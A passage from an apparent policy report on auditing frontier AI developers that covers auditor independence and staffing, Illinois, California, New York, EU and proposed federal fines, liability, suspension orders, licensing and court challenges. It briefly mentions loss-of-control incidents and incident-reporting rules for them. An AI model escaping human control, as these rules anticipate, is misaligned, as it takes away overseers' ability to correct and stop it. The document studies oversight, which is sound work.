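A small market also makes auditors more dependent on each client. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one, although the partner in charge of a major account may still be anxious to keep it. Losing one would hurt an AI audit firm with four clients far more. Investors have money at stake, follow company accounts and can sue if false figures lose them money, whereas a rejected job applicant may never know that an audit of the hiring tool exists.

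Manheim and colleagues take a different lesson from accounting and other regulated industries. They argue that AI needs permanent audit standards boards to keep revising what auditors check and how. They consider a collection of fixed standards harmful as well as insufficient, because organisations will write inconsistent ones that soon go out of date. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard written for the first version would have left out much of what the product could do by then.

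The proposed board would do a different job from an accounting-style supervisor. It would require auditors to test whether a model can carry out a long task using software tools, and rewrite the test when models changed. A supervisor would check that auditors had run the test properly. One organisation could do both jobs, but it would need one team to investigate whether auditors followed a standard and another to investigate whether the standard was any good.

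Manheim and colleagues want people harmed by AI to join developers, auditors and governments in deciding what auditors examine. This would give the ethics community more influence than California's working groups guarantee it. They also warn that industries such as pharmaceuticals have captured standards bodies before. A board that can update a standard quickly can also weaken it quickly, and developers can afford to send more experts to every meeting. The board could reduce this risk by publishing drafts, explaining each change and paying representatives of the public for their time.

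### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

Anthropic and OpenAI have engaged only a few outside assessors, and several of them specialise in one kind of question. Large accounting firms have many more staff and long experience of checking internal controls, but their European audits excluded the algorithms. The most practical arrangement for Illinois may be to pair an accounting firm, which would examine records and management, with a technical organisation, which would examine the models.

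The number of people needed depends on how ambitious the audits are. Suppose the law covers ten developers, and each compliance audit takes eight people four months:

10 × 8 × 4/12 ≈ 27 full-time auditors

The industry could probably find 27 qualified people by 2028. If each developer instead needed a permanent team of 20, the total would be 200 people with skills that developers are also competing to hire. Independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for the companies that build them.

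California's system will start too late to help with the first Illinois audits. The California agency has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins, to decide how IVOs qualify, and it will still have to process applications after that.

Audits would be easier to fund than to staff. If the ten audits cost $1 million each and back-checks added a fifth, the total would be $12 million a year. That is $1.2 million per developer, which companies of this size could easily afford. A public fund could collect this as a levy and pay the auditors, as the central pool did in Gujarat.

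Without such a fund, an auditor must rely on developers' fees, government money or donations. Donations free it from depending on the companies it audits, but donors have their own priorities. A foundation worried about catastrophe may pay for tests of a model's cyberattack skills but not for bias audits. A non-profit auditor also has to decide whether to refuse gifts from developers' employees, who may own shares in the company it examines.

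More auditors would not make the science more settled. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that people disagree about which AI risks matter most and how they might arise, and that it is hard to predict how a system will be used or misused. By 2028, there should be enough auditors to check whether developers kept their promises, but probably too few to assign at random to frontier developers. A state that doesn't want developers to choose their own auditors will therefore have to match auditors to companies deliberately and publish its reasons.

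## What happens when a company fails or refuses an audit?

A well-chosen auditor can write an honest report, but somebody else has to act on it. Suppose that in 2029 an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer released a model without running the bioweapons test it had promised in its safety framework. The auditor gives the report to the developer and has no duty to tell the state, which receives only the redacted copy that the developer must publish within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to carry out an auditor's recommendations or give any official the power to order the developer to fix the problem or take the model off the market.

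The Act penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue under it. The Act does not affect other legal rights, so a person injured by the model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the audit report as evidence.

Failing to hire an auditor is a separate violation. A developer that hires one but withholds records would be harder to punish, because the penalty provisions don't list obstruction. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

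The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much tighter procedure for the very largest developers, which begins when the licensed verifier (IVO) sends its report to the developer and the government:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
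- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

A developer that missed one of these deadlines could be fined for every day it was late. But the bill doesn't clearly require developers to follow the recommendations, and a developer might meet its duty to respond by truthfully writing that it will do nothing. The Commerce Department would have to resolve this in its rules, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO could also refer violations to federal and state attorneys general. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

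### Would the fines deter anyone?

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's limits are the same, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

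| | Highest fine | Who can seek or impose it | Does it cover refusing outside scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | Yes, from 2028 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | No audit duty to refuse |
| **California SB 53** | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No audit duty to refuse |
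| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | European Commission | Yes, if the developer denies the Commission access to a model |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes |

A developer deciding whether to break a rule would compare what it saves with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and fined multiplied by the fine. At even odds, a first violation in Illinois costs:

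0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

The fine therefore deters only violations that save less than $500,000. Even the $3 million maximum is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins. Suppose the skipped bioweapons test would have delayed the model by two weeks, at a cost of $1 million a day in lost sales. The developer saves $14 million by skipping it, so with a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $28 million to deter the violation. With a $3 million limit, the developer would gain $11 million even if it were certain to be caught.

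Refusing the audit is easier to deter because everyone can see that the report is missing. But the fine for a first refusal cannot exceed $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' guess at the cost of a moderate audit. A developer with something to hide could pay the fine instead of the audit fee and be no worse off that year. In later years, the $3 million limit on fines would make refusal more expensive than compliance, but still cheap for a company protecting a major product.

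European fines rise with a company's turnover. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is €300 million, so an even chance of being fined makes the expected penalty €150 million. All these figures are ceilings, and a court or regulator can impose much less.

Legislators in California and New York had considered higher fines. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) contains an earlier text of the RAISE Act with a $10 million penalty. New York's governor pressed for much lower amounts, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". With even odds of being imposed, a $10 million fine would deter violations worth up to $5 million, which is more than the lower fines would deter but still not enough to prevent the skipped test.

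A state can also raise the chance of catching a violation. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report one to the attorney general. The Act's protection covers only employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who learned about the skipped test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Incident reports could help too, but Illinois requires one for a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, California's AB 1 would expand reporting to cover the kind of loss-of-control incidents seen in summer 2026, with reports due within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

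Losing customers could cost a developer far more than a fine. A bank's contract could require the developer to disclose any material failure an auditor finds, and allow the bank to then leave without penalty. If a $20 million customer left over the skipped test, the developer would lose more than the delay would have cost. But only a few companies sell the most capable models, and a customer that had built its business around one of those models might stay whatever the auditor found.

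Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging more to cover an unaudited model, or by refusing to cover it. Health insurance is a precedent. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes it as an unofficial regulator, because insurers generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers. AI insurers, however, lack a long record of claims from which to price a catastrophe. They might also exclude the largest losses, which most concern the safety community.

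Bad publicity is the least predictable deterrent. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products without being fined, whereas Pornhub rejected its auditor's advice two years in a row. No company has yet failed an Illinois audit, so it is unclear how customers and insurers would react.

### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

A developer would have a strong reason to volunteer for audits if passing one reduced its liability. It would also know in advance what the law expected of it, which matters to a small company that one large lawsuit could destroy. But ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that compliance with a federal regime should not create immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law.

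ARI's argument is stronger as long as developers choose their own auditors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage for which the developer would be liable. The developer's expected liability is $10 million. If a favourable audit removed that liability, the people harmed would bear the loss, and the audit would be worth $10 million to the developer whether or not it made the model safer. An auditor known for leniency could charge accordingly.

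California's SB 813 lets a court consider an audit without treating it as conclusive. A developer could show that it had taken care by commissioning a thorough audit and fixing what it found, but the report would be used against a developer that had ignored a warning. This seems the best rule for now, because it rewards good audits more than easy ones. A legislature might later offer stronger protection for a specific risk that a state-assigned auditor had tested, but an audit of computer security should not help a developer whose chatbot encouraged someone to kill himself.

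The FRONTIER Act would leave developers' liability unchanged but protect the IVOs. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO that had assessed it only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would risk assessing a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the Act would also fully protect an IVO that had merely been careless. The main penalty for carelessness would be losing its licence, which the government would have to revoke if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have good reason to record the problems it found.

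### Orders to suspend a model

A fine punishes a developer after the event, when a dangerous model may already be in use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

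Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This changes the earlier calculation, because a developer earning $1 million a day from a suspended model would lose ten times as much by keeping it running.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. It would also require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This requirement is sensible because a developer can't obey an order to stop if it has no way of stopping. California's AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Its companion, SB 27, would go further and let the office limit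 the computing power that developers devote to frontier research, Newsweek reports.

Officials could easily get such a decision wrong. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its customers $50 million, and the feared incident would cause $1 billion in damage, the point at which property damage counts as catastrophic under the bill. The suspension is worth its cost only if the chance of the incident during those 45 days is above:

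$50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5%

For a $100 billion disaster, the figure falls to 0.05%. No one can measure such chances that precisely, so officials will sometimes stop safe models or leave dangerous ones running. They may lean towards stopping models, because the public would blame them for a disaster but might never notice the benefits lost to a delay. They might instead be too lenient with a company that has friends in government.

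The bill's wording makes abuse easier. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer might lose 45 days of business to a bad order. Legislators could fix both problems by requiring evidence that serious harm was likely soon and by allowing a judge to review the order within days.

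However, the government can already pressure developers without any of these safeguards. ARI says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which amounted to a "de facto" licensing scheme. An informal request has no published test, time limit or appeal. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also require the Secretary to publish final orders and to send Congress every order within three days. A clear emergency power could therefore give developers more protection than they have now.

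### Licences and government contracts

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had approved it. A developer that refused an audit could not sell its model, so the regulator would not need to catch or fine it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to test a new drug and uses the results to decide whether they may sell it. A company tests its drug as the FDA wants because it needs approval, and it behaves well because it will soon want approval for another drug.

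Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying this system would work for frontier AI. A drug is one identifiable molecule, but a model changes whenever its developer retrains it or gives it new tools. Drug regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can use statistics to estimate how often they occur. They can also see which trials a company has started, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and report only the good results. A drug in a laboratory threatens few people, while an AI model may be dangerous before anyone asks permission to release it.

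Drug regulation is manageable partly because there are fairly few companies, and frontier AI does share that feature. Licensing might therefore work for a narrow question with a good test, such as whether thieves could easily steal a model's weights. A licence certifying that a model was safe in general would have all the problems above, and large developers could afford the years of paperwork more easily than their smaller competitors.

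American law so far stops well short of this. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for reviewing models before release, but it is voluntary, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and nobody has to approve the model. A developer that never filed could owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

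A government can be stricter about what it buys, and could refuse a hiring tool without a recent bias audit or a general-purpose model whose developer had not let an auditor test it. This needs no new power over private companies, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The FRONTIER Act would expressly let states keep setting rules for their own purchases, so Illinois could still require audits of the AI it buys even if it could no longer require them by regulation. The pressure works only on companies that want government business, and officials could misuse it to reward political allies, though publishing the same audit terms for every bidder would make that harder.

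### Free speech and federal power

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that was due to take effect on 30 June. The law would require developers of AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to disclose information and reduce risks. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI argued an AI model is protected expression. The company also objected that the law would force developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products.

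The case first delayed the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the law was on hold before its start date and that legislators might replace or amend it. The pause did not settle whether a model counts as speech, so developers can make the same argument against other state laws.

An audit law is easier to defend than a law about what a model may say, but it still compels companies to publish information. American courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but are much more suspicious of requirements to state opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring a developer to say whether it ran a certain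 test should therefore be fairly safe, though one requiring an essay on whether its model was fair would be more likely to be struck down. Legislators can reduce that risk by having the auditor write the assessment and by letting sensitive parts go to a regulator in confidence.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case with a different argument, that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. This argument directly threatens the ethics community's demands, because an impact ratio measures such differences. New York City's law is less vulnerable to it, since the law makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't require them to change it. The argument would have little bearing on an audit of bioweapons tests.

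Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the president ordered a campaign against such laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) says the order, issued in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge them in court. The task force has to persuade judges because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Congress can override state laws directly, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for audits of catastrophic risk. The bill would still let states enforce civil rights and consumer protection laws against companies that use AI, such as employers. The two communities therefore face different federal threats, since Congress is more likely to displace state safety audits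 and the courts are more likely to weaken state rules on bias.

ARI thinks Congress should be able to override state laws only after passing strong federal standards, and only on the subjects those standards cover. This condition is sensible because Congress could otherwise replace the Illinois audit requirement with a federal duty that a later administration chose not to enforce.

### Foreign, open-weight and internal models

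Illinois applies its registration rule to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, so the rule would cover a Chinese company selling there. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no American staff or assets. The state could threaten the company's local customers or partners only if another law allowed it. The EU addresses part of this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives regulators someone to contact but not necessarily assets to seize. Illinois also excludes governments from its definition of a developer, so a model built by a foreign state's own laboratory would be exempt from the audit.

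Penalties cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Once a developer has published them, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Audits therefore need to happen before publication, and the bill accordingly treats the release of weights as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. Regulators would have to apply that rule carefully, since independent researchers rely on open weights to study models without a developer's permission.

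Auditors and regulators may not know that an internal model exists. A developer that hid a model from its auditor would probably also omit it from the summaries of internal risks that it sends to Illinois. Whistleblowers and records of computing power are the most promising ways to discover such a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's assessment would cover internal use, so an auditor who found a dangerous internal model could report it to the Secretary, who could suspend its use.

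### Enforcing an interpretability duty

The Illinois attorney general could prove that a developer had skipped its audit by showing that there was no report by the due date. If the Act had instead required every frontier model to be "sufficiently interpretable", the state would have to persuade a judge that the developer didn't understand its model well enough. The developer would present circuit diagrams, a list of features and an expert to explain them. The state's expert would call the explanation superficial, and the judge would have no agreed test for deciding who was right.

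The developer could also argue that the law was too vague to enforce, because American courts can refuse to punish people under a rule that doesn't tell them what to do. Even if the law survived, a low chance of winning would weaken it. If the attorney general had a 90% chance of proving a missed audit and a 10% chance of proving inadequate interpretability, a $1 million fine would produce very different expected penalties:

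- Missed audit: 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000
- Inadequate interpretability: 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

Raising the fine would not fully solve this, because a huge penalty under an unclear rule gives an official great power over companies he dislikes. He could accuse almost any developer of breaking the rule, since no developer fully understands its models. A suspension order based on such a rule would be even more dangerous.

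A legislature could make the duty enforceable by requiring specific actions instead, such as entering inspectors in a blind test with planted faults and filing the results by a fixed date. The attorney general could then sue over a missing or false report without having to prove how well anyone understood the model.
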